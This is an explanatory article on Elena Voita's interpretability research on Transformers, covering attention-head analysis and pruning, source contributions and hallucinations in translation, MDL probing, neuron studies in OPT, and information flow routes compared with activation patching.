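# Elena Voita on how to analyse language models, and her influence on interpretability research

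## What Voita has said model analysis is for

Elena (Lena) Voita is a natural language processing (NLP) researcher who works on interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. She began with four years at Yandex, the Russian search company, first on the search engine and then, according to Yandex's *Elena Voita*, as a research scientist alongside the Yandex Translate team. She took her doctorate at the University of Edinburgh under Ivan Titov and Rico Sennrich, who have co-authored many papers with her. Her homepage dates her time at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, to 2022–2024, and its latest entry is a sabbatical in 2025. Meta AI's *Elena Voita*, a staff profile, still lists her at FAIR in London, but her own page is more likely to be right.

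### How a Transformer works

Most of her work concerns the Transformer, the network design behind current language models and translation systems. A Transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output u to the vector x, so x becomes x + u, leaving aside some rescaling. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

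Tokens exchange information only in the attention blocks, each of which contains several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 to the positions it can read, takes the weighted average of the information there and passes the result to that token's residual stream. A table of these weights therefore shows which positions the head drew on. The feed-forward block processes one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Neuron i compares the vector at that position with a learned pattern and produces a number aᵢ, which in many models is exactly zero unless the match is good enough. The block then adds up the terms aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a fixed vector for that neuron.

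A Transformer for translation has two stacks. The encoder processes the source sentence, and the decoder generates the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the prefix, which is the part of the translation generated so far. Most large language models have only a decoder and continue whatever text they receive.

### Asking "How?"

Before neural networks took over, people decided what a translation system had to know. Statistical machine translation (SMT) combined a language model, which kept the output fluent, with a translation model, which kept it faithful to the source, and many features that engineers wrote by hand. In neural machine translation (NMT), a single network learns the whole task from pairs of sentences. The main question of Voita's talk in Austria, *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, was how NMT does this. In the abstract, she proposed to answer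 it "keeping in mind the traditional paradigm" (Voita, 2021). In her written version of the talk, the humans who used to give the model its instructions now face one that can already translate, and they are "confused, surprised, and asking 'How?'"

The comparison with SMT gave her something specific to look for. Her 2018 study of pronouns is the earliest case in the talk. The Russian translation of "it" depends on the gender of the noun it stands for, which may be in the previous sentence. Voita and her co-authors gave a translation Transformer the previous sentence, but let the model read it only through one extra attention layer at the top of the encoder, so that they could observe what it took from the context. When "it" meant a heart, the layer attended to the word "heart", and the pattern held generally. The model had learned to link pronouns to their nouns, which linguists call resolving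 anaphora, from the translation task alone. Translation quality also improved, "but this is not what we care about", Voita writes.

The researchers had built that model so that they knew where to look. An ordinary translation encoder has 48 unlabelled attention heads, and a table of attention weights shows which tokens a head attended to but not whether the translation depended on it. So in her 2019 work on attention heads, Voita first asked which heads contributed most to the predictions, averaged over a whole dataset. Only a few contributed much, and she then asked what those few were doing. This order is sensible because anyone who browses enough attention maps will find some that look meaningful. She kept to it at Meta. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024), with Voita as the last author, presents software for looking at what components do "only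 in cases where they are important for a prediction".

She also wanted explanations of why a model behaves as it does. In the abstract for her keynote *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita (2020) granted that earlier work had made interesting observations, but wrote that "an explanation of the process behind the observed behavior has been lacking". The keynote presented her own attempt at one. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared three training objectives: translation, ordinary language modelling (predicting the next token) and masked language modelling (restoring hidden tokens, as in BERT). They used the information bottleneck, a theory according to which a good internal representation of an input keeps what helps to predict the output and drops the rest. The training objective determines which output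 the model must predict, so it should also determine what information each layer loses or gains.

Their findings fit this. In a language model, the vector at each position starts as a representation of the current token and must become a prediction of the next one, and it gradually loses information about the input through the layers. Masked models first take in context and then reconstruct the token. Translation encoders refine each token with context and otherwise change it less. Voita later offered these results as a reason why masked training had produced better pretrained representations than next-token training, an open question when BERT was the leading model.

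### What a translation model relies on

Statistical machine translation used separate models for fluency and faithfulness to the source. In neural machine translation, a single network has to balance the two, and it sometimes produces a fluent sentence unrelated to the source, which researchers call a hallucination. The usual guess was that the model had stopped using the source and was continuing from the text it had already generated. Voita considered the evidence for this anecdotal because it consisted of a few attention maps from models "caught in action".

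To measure the balance, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from image recognition. It is a form of attribution, which estimates from one run of a model how much each part contributed to an output. The method passes the predicted token's score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer while keeping the total constant. If the total is 1, the source's share is 1 minus the prefix's share. They chose the method for this property. Other methods give an abstract importance score, but this one gives what the paper's abstract calls "the proportion of each token's influence".

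The source's share is 1 at the first token because there is no prefix yet. It falls as the translation grows, with a sharp drop at the token that ends the sentence. The more telling experiment gave the model a prefix from an unrelated sentence. Earlier research had shown that language models can recover from a gibberish prefix, but the translation model did not. Even a single unrelated token reduced the source's share at every later position.

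Voita connected this with exposure bias, which arises because a model sees only correct prefixes in training but has to build on its own mistakes in use. Voita (2021) told a Stanford seminar in *NMT Analysis* that models with exposure bias are "more prone to over-relying on target history", and hence to hallucinating. Models trained by minimum risk training, an objective free of this bias, ignored the source least. The method makes the shares add up to 1, which makes them easy to read but doesn't show that it divided the credit correctly. The comparison between models is better evidence that it did, because other researchers had already found that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations.

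Voita and colleagues then tracked the source's share through training. It fell, rose, then hardly changed, which suggested separate stages but didn't show what the model was learning in each. To find out, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) examined the translations themselves in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*. They found that a model at first ignores the source and emits the most frequent token, then frequent pairs and triples of tokens. Next it approaches word-by-word translation, and quality improves quickly. In the last stage, the word order becomes more natural for the target language. BLEU, the standard 0 to 100 score of how closely a translation matches reference translations, barely changes during this stage, so someone watching only BLEU would have thought training was over.

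In *A Journey on Interpretability Methods in NLP*, Voita (2023) made the agreement between the two studies the high point of the talk, saying that the views from inside and outside the model "show the same process". The agreement is somewhat informative because one study measured internal contributions and the other measured only outputs. Her remark in the same abstract that models learn to translate much as humans do, first word by word and later fluently, is less precise. It omits the first stage, in which the model produces common phrases unrelated to the source sentence.

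The stages also had a practical use. Non-autoregressive translation models, which do not generate their output token by token, usually learn from the translations of a fully trained ordinary model. Voita and her co-authors instead used translations the ordinary model produced after about 40,000 training steps, rather than 200,000. These translations had only slightly worse BLEU scores and a much simpler word order, and training on them improved a basic non-autoregressive model by more than 1 BLEU.

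Detecting hallucinations was a harder test of whether source contribution is a meaningful measure. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2023) annotated more than 3,400 translations produced without the artificial noise that earlier studies had used to provoke errors. Most existing detectors did badly, and the best was the probability the model assigned to its own translation. In a follow-up, *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita, Barrault and colleagues (2023) tested how far one could get with "nothing but the translation model itself". They flagged translations with a low source contribution, which doubled detection accuracy for the most severe hallucinations. Voita had devised this measure to understand models, and its ability to predict their failures is stronger evidence for it than any plausible-looking plot.

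Another method in the paper, which used a separate multilingual model to compare the meaning of the source and the translation, worked better. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita, Lam and colleagues, 2023) tested detection methods on 18 translation directions and found that conclusions from a single language pair largely failed to carry over to others.

### Measures without a human prompter, on models of full size

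Voita drew her questions from people's knowledge of translation, but she has been wary of letting people influence the answers. She first raised this concern about probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property, such as part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. Researchers commonly take a probe's accuracy as a sign of how well the vectors encode that property. But the accuracy also depends on the probe's size and settings, so a researcher can adjust these until the result looks reasonable. In March 2020 Voita wrote that she wanted a method that "does not require a human to tell it what to say". With Titov she proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the labels, a measure known as minimum description length.

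She was writing about probes there, but she raised the same objection four years later about activation patching. Researchers often use this technique to find which parts of a language model carry out a task, by swapping internal values between two carefully matched prompts. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) recommend attribution instead, partly because it does not need "a human to carefully design prediction templates" and so works for any prediction. Both proposals still leave some decisions to people, who choose which labels a probe must predict and look at an important head to decide what to call it. Voita has objected more narrowly to a researcher's choice of settings or examples that settles the result in advance.

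Her third theme, that analysis should be feasible on large models, is clearest in her work at Meta. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters and recorded only whether each feed-forward neuron was active. The paper describes this approach as light enough that it "can be done on a single GPU". The abstract of the 2024 software makes a related point about attention, that a large model has so many components that knowing which ones to inspect is a large part of the work. Measuring the importance of heads first was good practice with 48 of them and is almost unavoidable with thousands.

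### Her reasons for wanting to understand models

Voita teaches analysis as ordinary scientific work. In her online *NLP Course For You*, which grew out of classes she has taught at the Yandex School of Data Analysis since 2018, she calls analysis "an integral part of NLP" and gives it a section in each lecture. She also asks students to find flaws in an approach and to think about why or when something might help. In January 2021 she appeared on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The episode description, Metacast's *#039* (2021), lists segments on her focus on explaining models instead of chasing top scores and on where the research community is going wrong, but it does not include her answers.

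Voita gives her broadest reasons in her doctoral thesis, *Methods for natural language processing*. She calls the lack of interpretability a "major drawback" of neural models because a hidden decision process makes it harder to achieve "goals like trust, reliability and safety". Her later papers make trust and reliability more concrete. The abstract of *HalOmi* describes hallucinations and omissions as errors that undermine users' trust. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro, Voita and colleagues (2024) found that language models writing biographies tend to state correct facts first and drift into false ones, so stopping them earlier makes the text more accurate, though shorter.

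Voita has not explained "safety" in the same way. Her homepage, course page, talk abstracts and thesis abstract contain no statement on AI risk, alignment or governance, and one word in a list of goals is not enough evidence to infer her position.

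## Controlled experiments on attention heads and probes

Voita tested her approach with controlled experiments in two of her early studies. In 2019 she and her co-authors removed attention heads from translation models, and in 2020 she and Titov trained probes on random labels. Both studies used models that are now dated. The translation models were small by current standards, and ELMo, the language model in the probing study, isn't a Transformer.

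### Which heads matter, and what they do

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) examined models that translated English into Russian, German or French, with encoders of six layers and eight heads per layer. Earlier analyses had averaged the attention weights over all heads or kept only the largest weights. Voita and her colleagues instead ranked the heads first, using layer-wise relevance propagation.

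Voita and her co-authors used this method to find each head's relevance, meaning its portion of the predicted token's score. When a neuron adds up inputs u with weights W, each input receives the share Wu / ΣWu of the neuron's relevance. For example, if one input supplied 3 of a neuron's value of 4 and another supplied 1, a relevance of 0.8 is split into 0.6 and 0.2. They traced relevance back only as far as the encoder heads. They then summed the relevance of each head's neurons, divided by the total for the layer, and averaged over all the tokens generated for a held-out set of sentences. They later used the same method to measure the source's share of a prediction.

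In every layer, a few heads scored far higher than the others. Because of the division, the ranking compares heads only within a layer. It is also approximate, since the rules skip the network's non-linear activation functions.

The researchers then examined the attention maps, mainly those of the top heads, and described three roles:

- A positional head puts its largest weight on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was always the previous or the next token.
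- A syntactic head links words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Its accuracy has to be at least 10% higher than that of a baseline that always picks the most common relative position for that relation.
- A rare-words head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. This role had no fixed threshold.

The baseline for syntactic heads is important because an English adjective usually stands right before its noun, so a head that only attends to the adjacent word could appear to track grammar. On data from WMT, an annual translation competition, the best English–Russian head identified a verb's object 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. The figures for identifying a noun's adjective were 74% and 72%. The evidence for syntactic heads is therefore good for objects, fair for subjects and thin for some modifiers.

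All four models, three trained on WMT data and one on film subtitles, had a rare-words head in the first layer, and it was by far the most important head there. In the subtitles model, it picked out the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a token outside the 500 most common. Simply looking for heads that concentrate their attention on one token would have missed this head, because its attention was fairly spread out.

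### Removing the other heads

Most heads still had no known role. They might have been useless, or they might have done something equally important that is harder to name. To find out, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head i by a gate gᵢ, a number from 0 to 1 that doesn't depend on the sentence. They wanted to penalise the number of gates that weren't zero, but a count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. So they made each gate random, with a learned distribution that can put probability on exactly 0 and exactly 1, and penalised the expected number of open gates:

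loss = translation loss + λ Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

A larger weight λ closes more gates. Almost every gate ended up either nearly always open or nearly always closed, so the researchers could delete the closed heads and run the rest as an ordinary Transformer. λ controls the number of surviving heads only indirectly, as *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) points out, so anyone who wants exactly ten heads has to try different values of λ.

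On the English–Russian WMT data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On subtitles, where sentences are much shorter, removing all but 4 of the 48 heads lowered it by 0.25. With 17 heads left, the subtitles encoder still had heads for every role the researchers had identified.

Voita and her colleagues also pruned heads from all three types of attention in the model: the encoder's self-attention, the decoder's attention to its own prefix, and the decoder's attention to the encoder. The smallest WMT model kept 5, 9 and 12 heads of these types, out of 48 each, and scored 28.90 BLEU against 29.6 for the full model. A model with the same layout scored 28.41 when they trained it from scratch. The extra heads probably helped the model learn, even though they could be removed afterwards.

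The pruning experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Voita and colleagues drew from it. They took the survival of the specialised heads as direct confirmation that these heads were the important ones, but the encoder kept training while its heads were removed, so it could reorganise. The researchers froze the decoder to stop roles moving there, but roles did move within the encoder, where some positional heads began to track syntax as well. A pruned head could have done useful work until pruning moved that work to other heads. The retrained model's ability to do without 38 of its encoder heads therefore doesn't show that those heads did nothing useful before pruning.

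The evidence for the roles themselves is better. They survived pruning even when different heads had to take them over, and heads with these roles also tended to rank higher in relevance, which was computed on the model before any pruning.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, had meanwhile switched off heads in trained models without retraining them. They used BERT and a large English–French translation model with 16 heads per layer. In the translation model, removing one head at a time made a statistically significant difference to BLEU for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and in half of those cases BLEU went up. They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualification matters because two heads that do the same job will each look redundant while the other is there.

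Removing many heads at once was much more damaging. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how sensitive the model's loss was to each one, then removed them in order, lowest first. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance fell sharply. The closest comparison with Voita's result is their test on encoder self-attention alone, where the model scored around 30 BLEU with about 20% of those heads left, down from 36.05. Voita's encoder kept a similar share, 10 of 48, and lost 0.15 BLEU. The models and the ways of choosing heads differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, but retraining probably accounts for most of the gap.

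In both studies, though, a few heads matter far more than the rest, and the decoder's attention to the encoder is the hardest to do without. Leaving only one head in the last layer of that attention lowered the score of Michel and colleagues' model by 13.56 BLEU points. They also pruned a smaller model at successive stages of its training and found that all heads mattered about equally in the first epochs (passes through the data), and that a group of dispensable heads formed only later. This fits Voita's finding that a model with few heads does worse when trained from scratch than when pruned from a larger model.

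Later theoretical work makes the redundancy less surprising. In a simplified mathematical model with H heads and F hidden features to detect, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that about H − F heads can be removed with little loss, leaving roughly one per feature. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites both 2019 studies as evidence of redundancy, but also cites newer findings that a head's effect can depend on context. Importance scores averaged over a dataset therefore call for caution, since a head that matters only in unusual sentences will score low. The positional role has held up in later work, which found heads that attend to the previous token in Llama 2.

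### Why a probe's accuracy can mislead

If a probe predicts parts of speech from a model's vectors with 97% accuracy, the vectors may encode parts of speech clearly, or the probe may have learned most of the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to distinguish these cases. A control task gives each word type a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the tags.

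On ELMo vectors, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, and proposed choosing probes with high selectivity. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks, such as predicting random tags, as the check on probe accuracy.

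Probe accuracy also differs little between trained models and models with random weights. In Voita and Titov's experiments, a probe identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy using an ELMo whose layers above the word embeddings were random, and 97.8% using the trained model. Earlier researchers had obtained wider gaps by shrinking the probe or its training set. Voita objected that settings chosen to make a probe fail on one control task may not be reasonable for other tasks.

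### Measuring labels in bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) evaluated probes by the length of a message instead of by accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the vectors x and their labels y, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors have a clear structure with respect to the labels, she can use it to compress the labels.

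Without any learning, n labels in K classes cost

uniform code = n log₂ K

If Alice and Bob already share a trained probe p, Alice needs −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits to send the labels. A label takes one bit if the probe gives it a probability of one half, and almost no bits if the probe predicts it correctly with high confidence. This sum is the cross-entropy loss that people already use to train classifiers. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message length must account for it too. Voita and Titov accounted for it in two ways.

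The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and training produces a distribution β:

variational code = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]

Here E averages over weights θ drawn from β, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much β differs from α. A weight that doesn't need a precise value takes few bits to send. With a suitable prior, training also removes unneeded neurons, so researchers don't have to choose the probe's size.

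The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels with the uniform code. Both sides train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With S blocks,

online code = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1), for i from 1 to S−1

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs a lot of data makes the early blocks expensive.

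An invented example has two representations, A and B, and 1,000 labels in 4 classes. The labels take 2,000 bits to encode with the uniform code.

| Labels sent | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100, uniform code | 100 × 2 = 200 bits | 100 × 2 = 200 bits |
| Next 400 | 400 × 0.8 = 320 bits | 400 × 1.6 = 640 bits |
| Last 500 | 500 × 0.5 = 250 bits | 500 × 0.5 = 250 bits |
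| Total | 770 bits | 1,090 bits |

The two probes end up equally good, so a test of final quality would show no difference. B's code is 320 bits longer because its probe needed more data to reach that quality.

### What the bits revealed

The clearest result comes from ELMo's layer 0, which contains word embeddings without any context. The probe was more accurate there on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which is the wrong ranking. Code length ranked them correctly, with 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones using the variational code, and 173 and 302 using the online code. Voita and Titov describe the random tags' code as twice as long, but the ratio in their table is 1.6 to 1.7. The gap was much wider in layer 1, the first with context, where the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones.

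They repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten. In the online code, the real tags took between 163 and 173 kilobits, and the random tags took between 275 and 438. The setting can therefore change the size of the gap a good deal, though it never changed the conclusion.

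Random seeds, which set a probe's starting weights, also affected code length less than accuracy. Layer 1 ranked ahead of layer 2 by code length with all five seeds. By accuracy, it ranked ahead with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and behind with another (97.38% to 97.48%).

The sizes of the trained probes explain the code lengths. Each probe began with two hidden layers of up to 1,000 neurons. For real tags at layer 1, training left 664 inputs to the first hidden layer, 55 to the second and 35 to the output layer. For random tags, it left 824, 272 and 260. The probes needed far fewer neurons to express the regularity in the real tags than to memorise the random ones.

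Voita and Titov also compared the trained ELMo with the partly random one on seven tasks, and the trained model nearly always had the shorter code. One exception was coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random model (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). The two codes usually agree, which suggests that both are reliable, but this case is a reason to compute both when a difference is small.

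### Other ways to count information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also started from information theory and reached nearly the opposite advice. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The difference between them is the mutual information between the property and the representation. Any probe gives a lower bound on it, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large. They thought it made no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe learned the task. They also saw no reason to penalise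 probes for memorising, since memorisation is part of knowing a language, and noted that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table.

Pimentel and colleagues proved that, under their definition, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original sentence, as long as different sentences get different vectors. This is because one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. Perfect probes would therefore reveal facts about language and nothing about BERT. They concluded that the field should define "ease of extraction" rigorously, though they didn't attempt it.

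In the published version of their paper, Voita and Titov replied that MDL already does this. The part of the code that describes the labels corresponds to mutual information, and the part that describes the probe measures the effort of extracting the labels. This is a good answer because mutual information can't distinguish a plain document from an encrypted copy, whereas a code that includes the decryption method can.

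Hewitt returned to the problem with Ethayarajh and colleagues in *Conditional probing* (2021), using a different definition built on V-information, a measure of usable information from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). The researcher chooses a family V of probes, such as all linear ones, and measures how far the best member reduces uncertainty about the label. V-information ignores how much data the probe needed, so A and B in the example would tie if 0.5 bits a label is the best the family can achieve with either. Hewitt and colleagues regard the two measures as complementary. They also point out that, with MDL, someone must still choose what kind of probe Alice and Bob will train. MDL therefore only partly meets Voita's hope for a method that needs no human guidance.

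They also used conditional probing, which measures what a layer adds to the word embedding. One probe receives only the embedding, another receives the embedding and the layer's vector, and their results are compared. For ELMo, the usual comparison gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of layer 1's lead came from easier access to the word's identity, and the same may be true of its lead in Voita and Titov's results.

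Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) criticised MDL more directly in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showing that its ranking of two representations can depend on the size of the dataset. If, after the first 1,000 labels, B needed only 0.3 bits a label while A still needed 0.5, B would make up its 320 bits after another 1,600 labels, and from then on MDL would rank B higher. The order of the examples can also affect the result on small datasets, and MDL will rank two representations even when neither is good enough to solve the task. Whitney and colleagues propose that the researcher set an acceptable loss in advance and count only the bits above it. This makes the standard of success explicit but adds another decision for the researcher.

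MDL can also fail to distinguish models of clearly different quality. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied it to versions of CoVe, word representations learned from translation, and found that such models had indistinguishable code lengths. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

None of these measures shows whether a model uses the property that a probe finds. Voita and Titov froze ELMo and read its vectors, but never altered a vector to see whether the model's output changed. A short code shows only that the property is easy to extract. In the seven-task comparison, for example, the random layers of their partly random ELMo cut the variational code for part of speech to 273 kilobits, from 483 for the word embeddings alone, even though those layers were untrained and had never learned to use parts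 of speech.

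## Measurements of large language models, with Javier Ferrando

At Meta, Voita again studied what a model's parts do, this time in language models with billions of parameters. Her main collaborator was Javier Ferrando, an intern from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona. They studied feed-forward neurons and developed a method for tracing which parts of a model contributed to a prediction.

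### Neurons that never fire

The neuron study covered OPT, a family of openly available language models, and recorded only whether each neuron fired. OPT models use the ReLU activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, so each neuron is either on or off. Voita and colleagues loaded one layer at a time so that they could run even the largest models on one GPU.

In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on a sample of over 20 million tokens that included encyclopedia articles, code, legal documents and online discussions. The researchers called these neurons dead, but acknowledged that some might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. This is plausible because OPT's training data was about 9,000 times larger than the sample.

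Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Voita and her co-authors suggest that early layers deal mainly with words and short phrases, which are few enough that many can have their own neurons in a large model. Later layers handle meanings, which are too numerous for this.

Many of the live neurons in the early layers were very specialised. A token detector is a neuron that fires on up to five tokens and almost nothing else. To count as one, a neuron had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, most of them for variants of a single word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Each layer detected mostly different tokens from the layers below, so the layers together detected over 10,000 tokens, although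 no single layer detected more than about 1,500.

Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and comparing that vector with the model's output vocabulary shows which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Earlier researchers had looked at the tokens a neuron promotes most, and Voita and colleagues also looked at those it suppresses most. One neuron that detects "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors made the tokens that trigger them less likely.

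This suggests a mechanism for Voita's 2019 finding that a language model gradually loses information about the current token. The model seems to remove the information, rather than just obscure it with later additions. There is good evidence for what these neurons write, but weaker evidence for what effect they have, because the researchers didn't switch them off to see whether information about the token then lasted longer.

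### Neurons that track position

Some neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. This prompted the researchers to search for neurons whose activity depends on position, using mutual information:

I(act, pos) = (1/T) Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f)) ]

Here fₚ is how often the neuron fires at position p, f is how often it fires overall, and T is the number of positions, 2,048. A neuron that fires half the time at every position scores 0, while one that always fires at half of the positions and never at the others scores log 2, the maximum.

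Voita and colleagues kept neurons that scored above 0.05. By this formula, a neuron that always fires at the first ten positions and never afterwards scores at most 0.045, even though its activity depends only on position. The threshold may therefore have excluded some of the neurons that prompted the search.

In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off over repeating ranges of positions. Each neuron's ranges are shifted relative to the others', so together they cover every position. The largest models have no such neurons and track position less precisely. The researchers also trained a small model without any information about position, and it still developed positional neurons, though not the repeating kind.

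A popular account treats feed-forward layers as key-value memories, in which each neuron recognises a pattern in the text (the key) and promotes suitable next tokens (the value). Strongly positional neurons don't fit this account, because they respond to position regardless of the text and their vectors don't seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens. Token detectors fit it fairly well, except that they also suppress tokens.

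It is less clear how far the findings extend beyond the OPT models. Even among these, the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It applies layer normalisation, a rescaling step, after each block instead of before it. The researchers think this explains the difference, but they didn't train otherwise identical models to check.

The method also depends on ReLU's exact zeros. Many language models, including Llama 2, use smoother activation functions whose output is rarely exactly zero. A researcher counting dead neurons in those models would have to choose a cut-off, and the count would depend on that choice.

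### Tracing a prediction back through the network

Ferrando had already worked on attribution in Barcelona. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI, a method that estimates how much each input token contributes to an attention block's output. An earlier method measured each contribution by the length of its vector. That ignores the vector's direction, and a few dimensions with very large values can dominate the result. ALTI instead measures how close each contribution's vector is to the sum of all the contributions.

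Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT and two related models by deleting the tokens it ranked highest and measuring how much the model's confidence fell. ALTI beat gradient-based methods on every combination of model and dataset. It had also proved useful for detecting hallucinated translations, which is one reason Ferrando and Voita (2024) adopted its scoring rule in *Information Flow Routes*.

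Their algorithm works from the top of the network down:

1. Start with the final vector at the position where the model makes its prediction.
2. List the vectors whose sum produced it. These are the residual stream from before the last block and whatever that block added.
3. Score the importance of each one, and keep the connections that score above a threshold τ.
4. Repeat from every point that those connections lead to, until reaching the input.

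The remaining connections form the information flow route for that prediction. The algorithm scores each attention head's contribution from each earlier token separately but scores each feed-forward block as a whole, which is partly why feed-forward blocks usually appear more important than single heads.

If the vectors z₁ to zₘ add up to y, the importance of zⱼ is

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

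importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. Suppose (3, 1) and (1, 0) add up to (4, 1), whose size is 5. The first vector is at distance 1 from the sum, so its proximity is 4. The second is at distance 4, so its proximity is 1. Their importances are 0.8 and 0.2.

The rule gives a stranger result when one vector cancels part of another. If (5, 0) and (−1, 0) add up to (4, 0), the first vector has a proximity of 3. The second is at distance 5 from a sum of size 4, so its proximity is zero and the rule assigns all the credit to the first. Neither example is from the paper, but the second example follows directly from the formula.

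A part that only removes information can therefore get no credit, however much the prediction depends on the removal. This matters because Voita and Ferrando had found thousands of neurons that suppress the current token. The problem is smaller in practice, since those neurons also promote new tokens and the algorithm scores the whole feed-forward block together. But a head that mainly suppresses a wrong answer could still be left out of the route.

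### The argument with activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal values with values from a contrasting prompt to see whether the prediction changes. Ferrando and Voita object that someone has to design these prompts, that every component needs its own run, and that later components can compensate for the change, which researchers call self-repair. Their method avoids these problems because it only reads values from one ordinary run.

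Ferrando and Voita compared the two approaches on GPT-2 small, using two tasks for which other researchers had found circuits by patching. In indirect object identification, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes for this task consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, plus several that appeared on almost every prompt. When they compared these routes with those for prompts that had three different names, the extra heads cancelled out.

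The method took 5 seconds on 50 examples, while ACDC, an automated form of patching, took 8 minutes. The 8-minute figure comes from the ACDC paper, so the hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly hundredfold gap.

On the second task, Ferrando and Voita disagreed with Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), who had studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. The end year should be above 32. For the contrasting prompts, Hanna et al. replaced the last two digits of the start year with "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for "01" as for the original years. This didn't surprise them, since a year after "01" still requires a comparison, but they thought it contradicted the earlier study. When they used "00" instead, the heads became less important. They concluded that patching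 results are subjective because the results depend on the template.

Hanna and colleagues had chosen "01" for a different purpose, to change the number the heads pass on. After patching, a component that normally promotes years above 32 will promote years above 01, so the model should make larger errors. The contrasting prompt could still require the same kind of reasoning. The two results are compatible because a head can be equally important whether it passes on 32 or 01, even though swapping the two values ruins the answer.

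The "00" result is also hard to interpret. Requiring a year above 00 instead of 01 makes only one more end year valid, so the reasoning hardly changes. But GPT-2's tokenizer normally encodes "1700" as a single token and splits "1701" in two. Hanna and colleagues excluded single-token years from their main dataset, though they didn't give tokenization as a reason for choosing "01". The unusual input may explain part of the drop that Ferrando and Voita saw.

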